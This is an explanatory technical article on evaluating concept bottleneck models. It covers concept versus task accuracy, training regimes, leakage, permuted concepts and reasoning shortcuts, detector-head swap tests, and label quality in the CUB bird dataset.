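# Upstream and downstream evaluation of interpretable models: testing concept learning without a task model

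## Concept models and the two places to test them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts a set of named, human-readable properties of an input, called concepts, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea under this name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They built one model that grades knee arthritis from X-rays using findings such as bone spurs, and another that identifies bird species using attributes such as wing colour. CBMs are attractive because a person can read and correct the predicted concepts, whereas an ordinary network goes straight from pixels to label without this intermediate step.

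Because a concept model works in two steps, it can be tested in two places. Upstream evaluation tests whether the concepts are correct, without using the classifier that takes them as input. The term "upstream" comes from *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023). Downstream evaluation tests the whole model by its final predictions or its usefulness for a task.

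*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compares five copies of the first half of a bird model, which predicts attributes such as whether the main colour is black, whether the legs are grey, and whether the bill has an "all-purpose" shape. The copies differed only in the random seed of their training. For a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, an all-dark bird, all five gave black a probability of 0.99 or more. For grey legs they gave 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and they split in much the same way over the bill. The final prediction was Shiny Cowbird, another dark species, and it was wrong. The label alone shows only that the model failed, while the concept predictions also show that the colour was never in doubt and that the trouble lies with the legs and the bill.

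In symbols, x is the input, c is a list of k concept labels (each 0 or 1), and y is the label. The concept detector g maps x to k concept scores. The label head f maps those scores to a label, so the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

With the first of the five detectors and only these three attributes, g(x) for the ani is (0.99, 0.02, 0.03), and these three numbers are f's only input. Concept accuracy is the share of concept labels that g predicts correctly, averaged over the concepts. Task accuracy is the share of final labels that f(g(x)) predicts correctly. The letters vary between papers. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), for example, uses f for the detector and g for the head.

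The design is also used beyond images. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out that "typed decision models" share it. In these systems, the concepts are a fixed list of questions that a language model answers about an input, and the label head is a rule that turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action.

### Three ways to train the two halves

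Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes, and they matter here because they differ in what shapes the detector.

In independent training, the developer fits the two halves separately. The detector learns to predict the concept labels from the images, and the head learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. The two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the developer fits the detector in exactly the same way, holds it fixed, and then fits the head on the detector's predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising a combined loss over the training examples:

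$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

The first term, the task loss, penalises wrong species predictions. The second, the concept loss, penalises wrong attribute predictions, and λ sets its weight. The task loss affects the detector only in joint training. If a higher grey-leg score for the ani helps the head predict the species, the task loss pushes that score up, whatever colour the legs are.

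As λ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained joint models on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and cut λ from 1 to 0.01. Task accuracy stayed above 99%, but agreement between the detected and the true concepts fell from 98.5% to 51.6%, about the 50% that random guessing would give.

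The effect of λ depends on whether the formula sums or averages the concept losses. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for birds, and their formula sums the losses of 112 concepts. The average concept loss therefore gets a weight of 1.12, slightly more than the task loss. An implementation that averages the concept losses would need a λ of 1.12 for the same effect.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training gives the closest match between concepts and human meaning, but that the head learns from clean 0s and 1s and then has to work with imperfect predictions. Both points concern the head. Independent and sequential training produce the same detector, so an upstream test cannot distinguish the two regimes. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, task accuracy was 76.0% with independent training, 75.7% with sequential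 and 80.1% with joint, compared with 82.5% for an end-to-end network. Concept accuracy was close to 97% in all three regimes.

### What the detector passes to the head

A detector's raw output for a concept is a real number called the logit, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. A soft score is a graded value such as this probability. A hard score is either 0 or 1, usually set by a cutoff at 0.5. For the ani's grey legs, the second and fifth detectors gave soft scores of 0.59 and 0.99, which are very different inputs to the head but both become 1 when converted to hard scores.

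"Soft" concept values can be probabilities or logits. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models pass logits to the head. Passing probabilities instead lowered the joint model's task accuracy from 80.1% to 77.6%, but it made interventions, in which a person corrects concept values and the model predicts the label again, work better. To correct a probability, the person sets it to 0 or 1. A logit has no natural value for "present", so Koh and colleagues used an extreme value from the training data.

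Hard and soft concept models have similar task accuracy on birds. In *CBM-Bench*, a suite of metrics for concept models, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) report accuracies of 72% to 73% for three hard models, 70% for the standard soft CBM, and 73% for a network without concepts.

A concept embedding model (CEM) passes on a vector for each concept, a list of m numbers, rather than just a score. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed it for cases where the concept list leaves out something the task needs. In one of their examples, a black bird with a black beak might be a crow if it is medium-sized and a raven if it is large. If size is not on the list, the remaining concepts can't separate the two, but the vectors have room for such extra detail.

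For each concept i the CEM computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". A small scoring function takes the pair and outputs a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The head then receives the mixture

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}.$$

To correct the model on grey legs, a person sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1, so the head receives only the "present" vector for that concept. But both vectors are computed from the photograph, so the head can receive quite different numbers for two birds with the same probability of grey legs. In one experiment with 28 concepts and vectors of length 16, the head received 448 numbers, compared with 28 in a CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the vectors for "has white wings" and found that, among birds with white wings, the vectors for birds of the same species tended to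 lie close together.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained a CEM that reached 76.9% task accuracy. They then froze it and fitted a new linear classifier on its concept probabilities alone, which reached 69.7%. The same type of classifier fitted on the full vectors reached 75.0%, so the shortfall comes from information the probabilities leave out, not from a weak classifier. Testing a CEM's concept scores therefore covers what a user sees on the screen but only part of what the head uses.

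### The CUB birds

Most papers on concept models use the same dataset. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets used in 123 papers on these models since 2020 and found Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, in 72. The second most common, a set of animal photographs, appeared in 22.

CUB holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes how they collected the photographs from Flickr and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to annotate them. Every image has a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and yes-or-no answers for 312 attributes. The attributes fall into 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one part; belly colour alone has 15 options. The part positions have proved useful for checking which region of an image a detector relies on, although they were not made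 for concept models.

Hardly anyone trains on all 312 attributes. A single worker without birding expertise supplied each answer, and one worker's "red" belly is another's "rufous", so Koh and colleagues cleaned the answers up in two steps:

1. For each species they took a majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs had black wings according to the workers, every crow got black wings.
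2. They then kept only the attributes that were present, after the vote, in at least 10 species. This left 112.

The vote produces class-level labels, so every photograph of a Groove-billed Ani has the same 112 answers. The workers' original answers, which can differ from one ani to the next, are instance-level labels. The vote removes a good deal of noise, but also some real differences between birds of one species. Papers call both versions CUB, but concept accuracies on the two are not comparable.

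Caltech warns on the CUB download page that some of the dataset's photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large image collection on which most vision networks are first trained. Koh and colleagues' bird detector, like most others, started from such a network, so its training may have included photographs from the CUB test set.

### Three kinds of test

It helps to sort tests of a concept model by what the tester must have in hand.

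| Kind of test | What it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-only | Inputs and concept labels | Concept accuracy; removing the concept from the image |
| Label-probe | The above, plus task labels and a new classifier fitted on frozen scores | Species accuracy of the new classifier |
| Label-head | The above, plus the model's own label head | Task accuracy; intervention; swapping heads between models |

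In a concept-only test of the grey-leg score, the tester can compare the score with the label, blur the legs to see whether the score drops, or check whether the score stays high on birds that have grey legs but lack the attributes that usually go with them. Some of these tests need an extra annotation, such as the position of the legs, but none of them involves the species.

For a label-probe test, the tester freezes the detector, collects its scores and trains a small new classifier, the probe, to predict species from those scores. The probe measures how much information the scores contain about species, and a grey-leg score that is wrong about legs can still contain a lot. Only concept-only tests are therefore upstream in the strict sense, even though a label-probe test doesn't use the model's own head either.

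Label-head tests include any test that depends on how the model itself uses its concepts. A less familiar example is the swap test of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, who trained several CBMs separately and paired the detector of one with the head of another. If "grey legs" means the same thing in both models, the mixed pair should work about as well as the originals. On CUB, with λ at 1, it did, with accuracy falling from 70.7% to 70.2%.

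Published suites often mix the three. CBM-Bench measures five properties of models with labelled concepts. Three of them need no species labels: whether a concept's evidence lies in the right region, whether that evidence looks alike across images, and whether each true concept has one predictor of its own. The fourth, the leakage score, measures surplus information about the label. It uses the species labels but estimates that information directly, without fitting a probe. The fifth is how task accuracy changes as concepts are deleted or restored, which requires the head.

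### Training alone and testing alone

"Testing the detector by itself" can mean two experiments. In the first, which Heidemann and colleagues used, the researcher trains a detector on concept labels only, with no task, and tests it. In the second, the researcher freezes the detector of a trained model and tests it without the head.

Training a concept detector without a task model gives the same detector as independent or sequential training, because the task loss doesn't affect the detector in either regime. In joint training it does, so the detectors may differ. Heidemann and colleagues justified leaving out the task partly by arguing that all three regimes reach similar concept errors, and Koh and colleagues' figures for birds support this.

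Saralajew and colleagues found a case where it fails badly. They trained a network whose features each depend on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, once on concepts only and once jointly. Concept accuracy was 90.4% in the first run and 70.6% in the second. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold between "present" and "absent", also fell, from 83.2% to 72.4%. Meanwhile, the accuracy of a probe predicting the bird's species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%.

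This network was unusually restricted, and an ordinary joint CBM in the same study kept a concept accuracy of 94.8%. So joint training does not always do this damage, and a concept-only run cannot show when it will. Training without a task shows whether a given network can learn these concepts from these labels, which is what someone choosing a dataset or an architecture needs to know. Freezing shows what one particular model has learned, which is what matters for a joint model about to go into use. A developer who builds a typed decision model on an existing language model has no training run to vary, and can only test the detector as it is.

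## Why final accuracy cannot show whether concepts were learned

A concept label records that a bird has a yellow belly, but not where in the photograph the belly is. If nearly every bird with a yellow belly also has yellow underparts, a network can score well on both concepts by detecting only one. Heidemann and colleagues argue for upstream evaluation because of this problem, asking "whether the concepts can be learned correctly in the first place", given a set of labels and the correlations among the concepts.

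If the training images rarely show a yellow belly without yellow underparts, a different label head won't separate the two concepts. In experiments on birds, traffic signs and computer-generated shapes, Heidemann and colleagues found that networks do confuse strongly correlated concepts, and that accuracy on an ordinary test set can hide this confusion.

### What the criticisms of 2021 measured

Two papers had already criticised concept models in 2021, both looking mainly at what information a label head can extract from the concept scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) studied models that grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten findings. They trained models that used only one of the ten, and compared each with an "oracle", a classifier that predicts the grade from the true value of the same finding. A single finding predicts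 the grade fairly poorly, and the oracle's root-mean-square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models with one concept score had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten. That score must have contained much information about the grade that the finding itself lacks.

The sequential models came much closer to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the problem to joint training. But the sequential models still slightly outperformed the oracle on nine of the ten findings. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed one way this can happen in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a detector for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, without using any task labels. They then used a head to classify digits as odd or even from the detector's two probabilities.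 The true concept labels were all 0, so they would allow no better than 50% accuracy, but the head reached 69%. The probabilities vary with how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5, which gives clues to which digit it is.

Neither result shows whether a score is right about its own concept, since a grey-leg score that contains many clues to the species can still be right about the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues also examined the detector alone, by mapping which parts of a photograph influenced each score. The "leg color" score did not depend on the legs, whether the detector was trained jointly or independently. They suspect that the mapping methods partly explain this, but the result still suggests that training a detector without the task does not guarantee that it is sound.

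### Renaming concepts without changing a prediction

A model can predict every label correctly while every concept has the wrong name. The proof takes one line. Let π be a permutation, that is, a rule for reordering the list of k concept scores, and let π⁻¹ be the rule that restores the original order. Take any model with detector g and head f, and build a new one with detector g′ = π∘g, which reorders the scores, and head f′ = f∘π⁻¹, which puts them back before using them. Then for every input x,

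$$f'(g'(x)) = f\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(g(x)))\big) = f(g(x)).$$

The two models give the same output for every possible image, so no amount of task-labelled test data can distinguish them. But if π moves the "grey legs" score, one of the models displays another concept's score under that name.

Take two concepts, curved beak and black wings. Suppose each is present in half of all birds and that neither says anything about the other. The original detector is perfect, and π swaps the two scores:

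| Curved beak | Black wings | Share of birds | Score shown as "curved beak" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 25% | 0 | No |
| No | Yes | 25% | 1 | No |
| No | No | 25% | 0 | Yes |

Accuracy on "curved beak" falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance level, and accuracy on "black wings" also falls, but task accuracy does not change.

Concept accuracy easily reveals the swap here because the concepts are balanced and independent. If two balanced concepts have correlation ρ, a detector with their names swapped still labels each one correctly in (1 + ρ)/2 of images, which is 95% when ρ is 0.9. Accuracy also stays high when the concepts are rare. If two independent concepts each appear in a tenth of images, the swapped detector's accuracy on each is 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%. A tester who suspects a swap can check the images that contain exactly one of the two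 concepts, where the swapped detector gets both labels wrong every time.

The renamed model is no harder to train. Reordering the scores only requires reordering the detector's final outputs and the head's matching input weights, so the network's size and task loss stay the same. A linear head can just as easily undo a reversed score, where a high value means "absent", by flipping the sign of one weight and adjusting a constant. With 10 concepts, there are 10! orders and 2¹⁰ patterns of reversal, giving about 3.7 billion versions of one model with identical predictions. The version with the right names has an advantage only in the concept loss, and that advantage disappears as the loss's weight λ goes to zero.

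When the detector stays fixed, the head's accuracy depends on which concept goes to which input. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave the heads of their bird models the true concept labels and got accuracies of 98% to 100%. When they shuffled which concept went to which input, accuracy dropped to about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. Shuffling leaves accuracy unchanged only if the detector and the head change together, as they can in joint training.

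*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) states the equivalence more generally, allowing any reordering plus an invertible change to each concept. It counts a renamed model as a success because, in its setting, the learned concepts start without names and a person names them afterwards by matching each one to a true concept. In a CBM the names come first, so the same model is a failure. It gives its user false reasons, and a person who corrects "curved beak" changes what the head receives about black wings.

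### When renaming cannot repair the concepts

A model can also reach the right answers with concepts that have lost information, and renaming those concepts cannot restore it. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. In an example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a model must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. The intended concepts are the digits themselves, but a model that only sorts each digit into odd or even will answer just as well.

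A CBM trained on this task without concept labels had an F1 score of 0.90 for its answers, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 for its concepts, even with the best-fitting names that could be found for them. On pictures of simple 3D objects, the answers scored 0.99 and the concepts 0.19. There are also many more possible shortcuts when the model has to learn the head as well. With digits from 0 to 4, there are exactly 64 shortcuts if the parity rule is fixed in advance and about 100,000 if the head is learned.

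Fixing the head does not ensure that a model learns the right concepts if the head's rule treats two concepts alike. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Swapping the two concepts leaves the "or" unchanged, so here f∘π⁻¹ = f. The car will also stop whenever it should if its "red light" score responds to both concepts and its "pedestrian" score stays at 0. But if someone reuses that detector in an emergency vehicle, under a rule that allows it to proceed when no pedestrian is on the road, the vehicle will drive on with a pedestrian in front of it because the "pedestrian" score is still 0.

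Some tasks do force a model to learn the right concepts. If the two-digit task asks for the sum itself and the addition rule is fixed, a model that applies one detector to both digits can't get 0 + 0 = 0 right unless it recognises zeros as 0, and the other digits follow in the same way. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that this task has no shortcuts. Even a CBM with a learned head and no concept labels scored 0.99 on the concepts, once they had matched its learned concepts to the concept names. So high task accuracy can be evidence that a model learned the right concepts, but only for someone who has already analysed the task and ruled out shortcuts, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the task has any.

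### Exchanging detectors and heads

The swap test of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, which combines one run's detector with another run's head, should reveal wrong names of this kind. If the head treats the third score as "red" but the detector uses that position for "large", the combined model should fail even though both original models work.

Their synthetic images each show one circle, square or triangle that is red, blue or green, small or large, and on the left or the right. That gives 10 yes-or-no concepts. The task is to sort the images into five classes by shape and colour. At each of three values of λ, they trained five joint models that differed only in their random seed, then tried every detector with every head, giving 5 matched and 20 mismatched pairs. They measured the effect of a swap as the head's accuracy with its own detector minus its accuracy with another model's detector.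 They also gave each head the true concept labels directly.

| λ | Matched accuracy | Swapped accuracy | Agreement with true concepts | Accuracy of the head on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

Matched accuracy, which a paper would normally report, barely changes. Guessing among five equally common classes would give 20%, so a head with a borrowed detector performed close to chance at λ = 0.01. Most of the drop had already happened by λ = 0.1. Weak detectors can't fully explain it, because the last column shows that the heads also failed when they received perfect concepts. They had learned to work with something other than those concepts.

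Swapped accuracy at λ = 0.01 varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this to each run learning its own permutation of the concepts, so that a few pairs match by chance. The results would also fit detectors that merge or mix concepts. Matching each score with the true concept it follows most closely, as Bortolotti and colleagues did, could distinguish these explanations. If the concepts are only permuted, agreement should then return to nearly 100%.

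The CUB models passed the test, losing half a point on average. Individual exchanges ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 3.7, but almost all of that variation came from one weak detector. It scored between 66% and 68% with every head, while the other four scored between 70% and 72%. Anyone who runs this test should look at the result for every pair, because the average doesn't separate detectors that use concepts differently from detectors that are simply worse.

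The five bird detectors could pass this test without having learned the concepts. They learned from the same photographs and labels, and all started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so they could easily have picked up the same shortcut. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of a dataset in which wings always appear against a blue background. If all five detectors take the blue as evidence of wings, every head receives scores like those it was trained on, and the swap doesn't lower accuracy. The same would happen if all five inferred a yellow belly from yellow underparts.

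The paper's attempted remedy was to train one detector with five heads at once, so that it could not adapt to the quirks of a single head. This made the detectors much more interchangeable but only slightly more accurate. At λ = 0.1, swapped accuracy rose from 26.1% to 48.6%, while agreement with the true concepts rose only from 56.6% to 62.3%.

Averages over all concepts can also hide disagreement about a single concept. The five detectors whose outputs differed so much for the Groove-billed Ani's legs belong to the same joint bird models that passed the swap test. The test is attractive in practice because it needs task labels but no concept labels. However, it requires several full training runs, and explaining a suspicious result still requires concept labels.

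### Correct concepts and wrong answers

Task accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, and the clearest case comes from CBM-Bench. Alshami and colleagues designed this suite because most papers report little besides concept and task accuracy. They ran its checks, such as those for leakage and grounding, on six models with labelled concepts, all built on the same type of image network and each trained three times. They chose datasets with class labels, concept labels and outlines of the relevant image regions so that every check could use the same model and images. The datasets differ greatly in how many concepts they offer. CUB has 112 concepts for 200 classes, PartImageNet has 40 for 158, and their version of Pascal-Part has 89 for 20.

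A separate set of checks covers five models that discover their own concepts without labels. One of these checks tests whether a single discovered concept covers several things that look quite different. Alshami and colleagues do not rank the models overall. They do add the scores for leakage, poor grounding and overlap between concepts, with equal weights, to get an "intervention risk", but they call it a heuristic and report the three scores separately.

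On PartImageNet, the three hard models had a concept accuracy of 98% but a task accuracy of only 9% to 10%, while an ordinary network without concepts reached 77% on the task. Alshami and colleagues also trained a classifier on the true concept labels, and it reached only about 12%, so detecting every concept correctly would have raised the hard models' task accuracy by only two or three points.

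This happens because *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts its 158 classes into 11 broad groups and gives every class in a group the same list of parts. All 46 classes of four-legged animal share head, body, foot and tail. Horns count as part of the head, so a Gordon setter gets the same four labels as a horned mammal. If the concepts revealed only the group, and all classes were equally common, the best strategy would be to guess the same class every time for a given group, which would be right 11 times in 158, or 7% of the time. The rest of the 12% presumably comes from differences in which parts are visible in each photograph.

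The 98% also needs a baseline. By Alshami and colleagues' counts for the training images, an average image contains about 3 of the 40 parts, so a detector that always answered "absent" would score about 92%. The trained detectors made fewer than one mistake per image, compared with about three for this baseline, so they had learned a good deal, but less than "98%" suggests.

The soft models reached 71% to 75% on the same task, with concept accuracies of 98% to 99%. Since the true concepts support only about 12%, most of that performance must come from other information in the scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that hard models cannot leak in this way, because their detectors train without the task and their scores are only 0s and 1s. Someone who saw only the soft models' task accuracy would conclude that 40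 parts are nearly enough to identify 158 classes. The hard models' 10% alone would show that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the detector, the head or the list of concepts. Identifying the list as the cause requires the concept accuracy and the result of the classifier on true concepts.

Heidemann and colleagues infer that a better concept detector will lead to a better task model, since the task model takes the detector's output as its input. That is reasonable when the concepts contain the information the task needs. On PartImageNet, however, a better detector could hardly have improved the task model.

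Ranking models by task accuracy also does not put the best concept detectors first. On CUB, MCBM, which adds random noise to its concept representations during training, had the highest task accuracy of the six concept models, at 74%. Its concept accuracy was 72%, compared with 95% or 96% for the other five, and its task accuracy gave no sign of this gap. The 72% may overstate the problem, because a detector can rank images correctly and still have its scores on the wrong side of the cutoff.

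### Reading the two accuracies together

When a model's concepts are good but its answers are poor, the fault may lie in the head that turns concepts into answers, as well as in the list of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM to judge whether two digits have an odd sum, with full concept labels but without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. Its F1 score was 0.97 on familiar kinds of pair and 0.40 on the missing kind. Even with the true digits as input, the head scored only 0.31 on the missing kind, so much of the fault lay in the head. Also training the head on the true digits raised the model's score on those pairs to 0.97.

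A tester can distinguish the two situations by training a classifier on the true concepts. If the classifier fails, the concepts are insufficient for the task. If it succeeds, they are sufficient, and the tester should check the head or the few concepts that most affect the answer. In the table, concepts are "good" if their scores beat a fair baseline, such as the score of a detector that always answers "absent".

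| Concepts | Task accuracy | Diagnosis | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The concepts match their labels and the model can do the task with them. | Whether the detector relies on correlated concepts or background, which both figures can miss |
| Good | Poor | The concept list is too coarse, as on PartImageNet, or the head is at fault. | A new classifier on the true concepts |
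| Poor | Good | The scores have the wrong names or carry other information, as on the synthetic shapes at low λ. Explanations and corrections are unreliable. | Whether matching scores to concepts afresh restores agreement |
| Poor | Poor | The detector has failed. The head and the concept list may or may not be sound. | The model's own head, and a new classifier, on the true concepts |

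## Checking the concept labels before training

The table above counts concepts as good if the detector's scores match their labels. That is only reassuring if the labels describe what the images show. Suppose a photograph has the label "grey legs" although a branch hides the legs. A detector that looks for legs will probably get this one wrong, while a detector that guesses from the species will get it right. An evaluator should therefore check the labels before trusting any score based on them, and most of the checks need no training:

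1. Find out who or what supplied each label, and what happened to missing or uncertain answers.
2. Check that a person could see the concept in the image.
3. Count how often a concept's label varies among images of the same class.
4. Measure how strongly the concepts correlate.
5. Train a simple detector for each concept and see which concepts it can learn.

The order matters because each result affects how to interpret the later ones. For instance, a concept may look easy to learn only because its label is the same for every image of a class.

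### Who supplied the labels

Skirzyński and colleagues also checked the ten most common datasets in their count for four faults: labels with annotator errors or uncertainty, missing values, concepts that depend on the annotator's opinion, and tasks in which correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose. Every dataset had at least one.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Concepts | Noisy | Missing | Subjective | No clear use |
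|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 37,322 | 85 | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| SkinCon | Skin lesion type | 3,230 | 48 | Yes | | Yes | |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | | | Yes | |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| OAI | Knee arthritis severity | 36,369 | 10 | Unknown | Yes | | |
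| PH2 | Melanoma | 200 | 7 | | | Yes | |
| CEBaB | Restaurant ratings | 15,089 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DTD | Material texture | 5,640 | 47 | | | Yes | Yes |

Subjectivity is the most common fault, and more careful annotation can't remove it. Two careful dermatologists, for example, may still disagree about a pattern in a mole. Measuring how often annotators disagree requires several annotators per image, and CUB has only one. Subjectivity is the only fault in Derm7pt and PH2, but both datasets are small.

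The table records whether a fault exists but not how severe it is. Two datasets with noisy labels could have error rates of 2% and 20%, and a concept accuracy of 95% would mean something different on each. Saralajew and colleagues' audit gives some figures for CUB.

### Whether the concept is visible

The CUB workers rated their certainty about each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Saralajew and colleagues found that the workers often could not see fine details, such as those of the wings and tail. The class-level labels still mark a concept typical of the class as present in photographs where it is not visible.

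With per-image labels, an evaluator can leave out answers about parts that aren't visible or give them less weight. Saralajew and colleagues trained on the workers' answers and multiplied each answer's loss by 0.1, 0.4, 0.75 or 1, depending on how certain the answer was. Keeping only the definite answers would have discarded about 45% of the image-concept pairs.

Visibility also depends on the resolution of the image the network receives, often only 224 by 224 pixels. Skirzyński and colleagues built a dataset of cartoon robots in which they could control the resolution. At low resolution, a machine could still detect some features that people could no longer see, such as the type of mouth, but neither could detect the knees. Whoever checks the labels should therefore look at the reduced image as well as the original.

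Other concepts cannot be seen in an image at any resolution, especially when a language model wrote the list. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from three published bird models, including "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", all of which had passed the developers' filters. A detector could still score well on "loud, rasping voice" by recognising the species that have one, so its score would not reveal the problem.

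### Labels that never vary within a species

Saralajew and colleagues compared CUB's two sets of labels directly. For image i and concept j, let $a_{ij}$ be the worker's answer, $\kappa_{ij}$ the worker's certainty, and $v_{ij}$ the class-level label. The agreement at certainty t or higher is

$$A(t) = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : \kappa_{ij} \ge t \text{ and } a_{ij} = v_{ij}\}}{\#\{(i,j) : \kappa_{ij} \ge t\}}.$$

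The two sets agree on about 82% of all pairs and about 84% of the pairs for which the worker was certain, so uncertain answers explain little of the disagreement.

According to the audit, the disagreements have three causes: some parts are hidden, the majority vote removes real differences within a species, and workers make mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues consider poor visibility a primary cause, but it does not seem to be the largest. In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the worker reported the concept and the class-level label marks it as absent, whereas hidden parts would mostly produce the opposite pattern. The majority vote is a better explanation, because where males and females differ in plumage, the sex that appears less often in the photographs gets the other's labels. Workers who reported things that were not there would also produce this pattern.

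A more serious problem for evaluation is that, with class-level labels, a model can reach 100% concept accuracy without ever examining a leg or a beak. It only has to recognise the species every time and look up that species' 112 answers in a table.

The lookup table works well even when the model sometimes gets the species wrong. If it recognises the species in a share a of images, and otherwise picks a species that has a share s of its labels in common with the right one, its concept accuracy is

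$$a + (1-a)s.$$

Koh and colleagues' network without concepts identified 82.5% of the birds. If the species it confused shared 85% of their concept labels, adding a lookup table to this network would give a concept accuracy of 97.4%. Koh and colleagues' concept models reached about 97%. If the confused species shared only 70% of their labels, the lookup table would still reach 94.8%.

Some real models work similarly. Debole and colleagues built their standard CBM for CUB on a network already trained to classify the 200 species. The network's 200 outputs, one for each species, feed a linear layer that produces the 112 concept scores. The model therefore starts with almost everything a lookup table needs, although training then adjusts part of the network, so the outputs may not remain pure species scores.

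Scoring the same model on both sets of labels gives some idea of what it has learned. Saralajew and colleagues did this for CBMs trained on each set:

| Training labels | Accuracy on class-level labels | Accuracy on workers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Class-level | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Workers' answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Their CEMs came within 0.3 points of these figures. The model trained on class-level labels lost more than 13 points when scored against the workers' answers. Its 81.1% is close to the 82% that a perfect copy of the class-level labels would score, so the comparison gives no sign that the model learned anything about individual photographs beyond what is typical of the species.

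Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a detector can only get well above 82% on class-level labels by using cues to the species. This is slightly too strong, because some of the disagreement must come from worker errors, which the majority vote corrects. An ornithologist who looked carefully at each photograph would probably agree with the class-level labels more often than the workers did. The second row of the table also suggests this, since the model trained on the workers' answers matches the class-level labels better than it matches those answers. This is possibly because training averages out some of the errors, though species cues could also have helped.

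A concept accuracy of 95% on class-level CUB labels is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that the model uses a lookup table. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) point out that Koh and colleagues tested their model only on species it had seen in training, where detecting concepts can't be distinguished from remembering species. A memorised table would be much less useful on new species. Bader and colleagues also generated bird images with one attribute changed, and none of the CBMs they tried recognised the new attribute even half the time.

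Training on the workers' answers makes the lookup strategy less effective, since a table of species cannot predict answers that vary within a species. A model can still use species cues, which help when an attribute is typical of the species. Training on these answers also lowers the reported concept accuracy, even if the detector is better.

### Why another study found 57.5% agreement

Bader and colleagues also compared the workers' answers with the class-level labels and report that only 57.5% agree. This comparison covers only images whose class-level label marks the attribute as present, and only the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112, so the result does not contradict the 82%.

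When Bader and colleagues counted both present and absent labels, they got 82.5% for all CUB concepts, almost the same as the audit, and 79.4% for the attributes used in SUB. The choice of attributes thus accounts for about three points of the difference, and leaving out the "absent" labels accounts for most of the rest.

A rough calculation shows why leaving them out matters so much. Suppose 20 of 100 image-concept pairs have the class-level label "present". The audit implies about 18 disagreements among the 100 pairs, and in about 6 of these the class-level label is "present" but the worker says "absent".

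| Class-level label | Pairs | Worker agrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Absent | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 82% |

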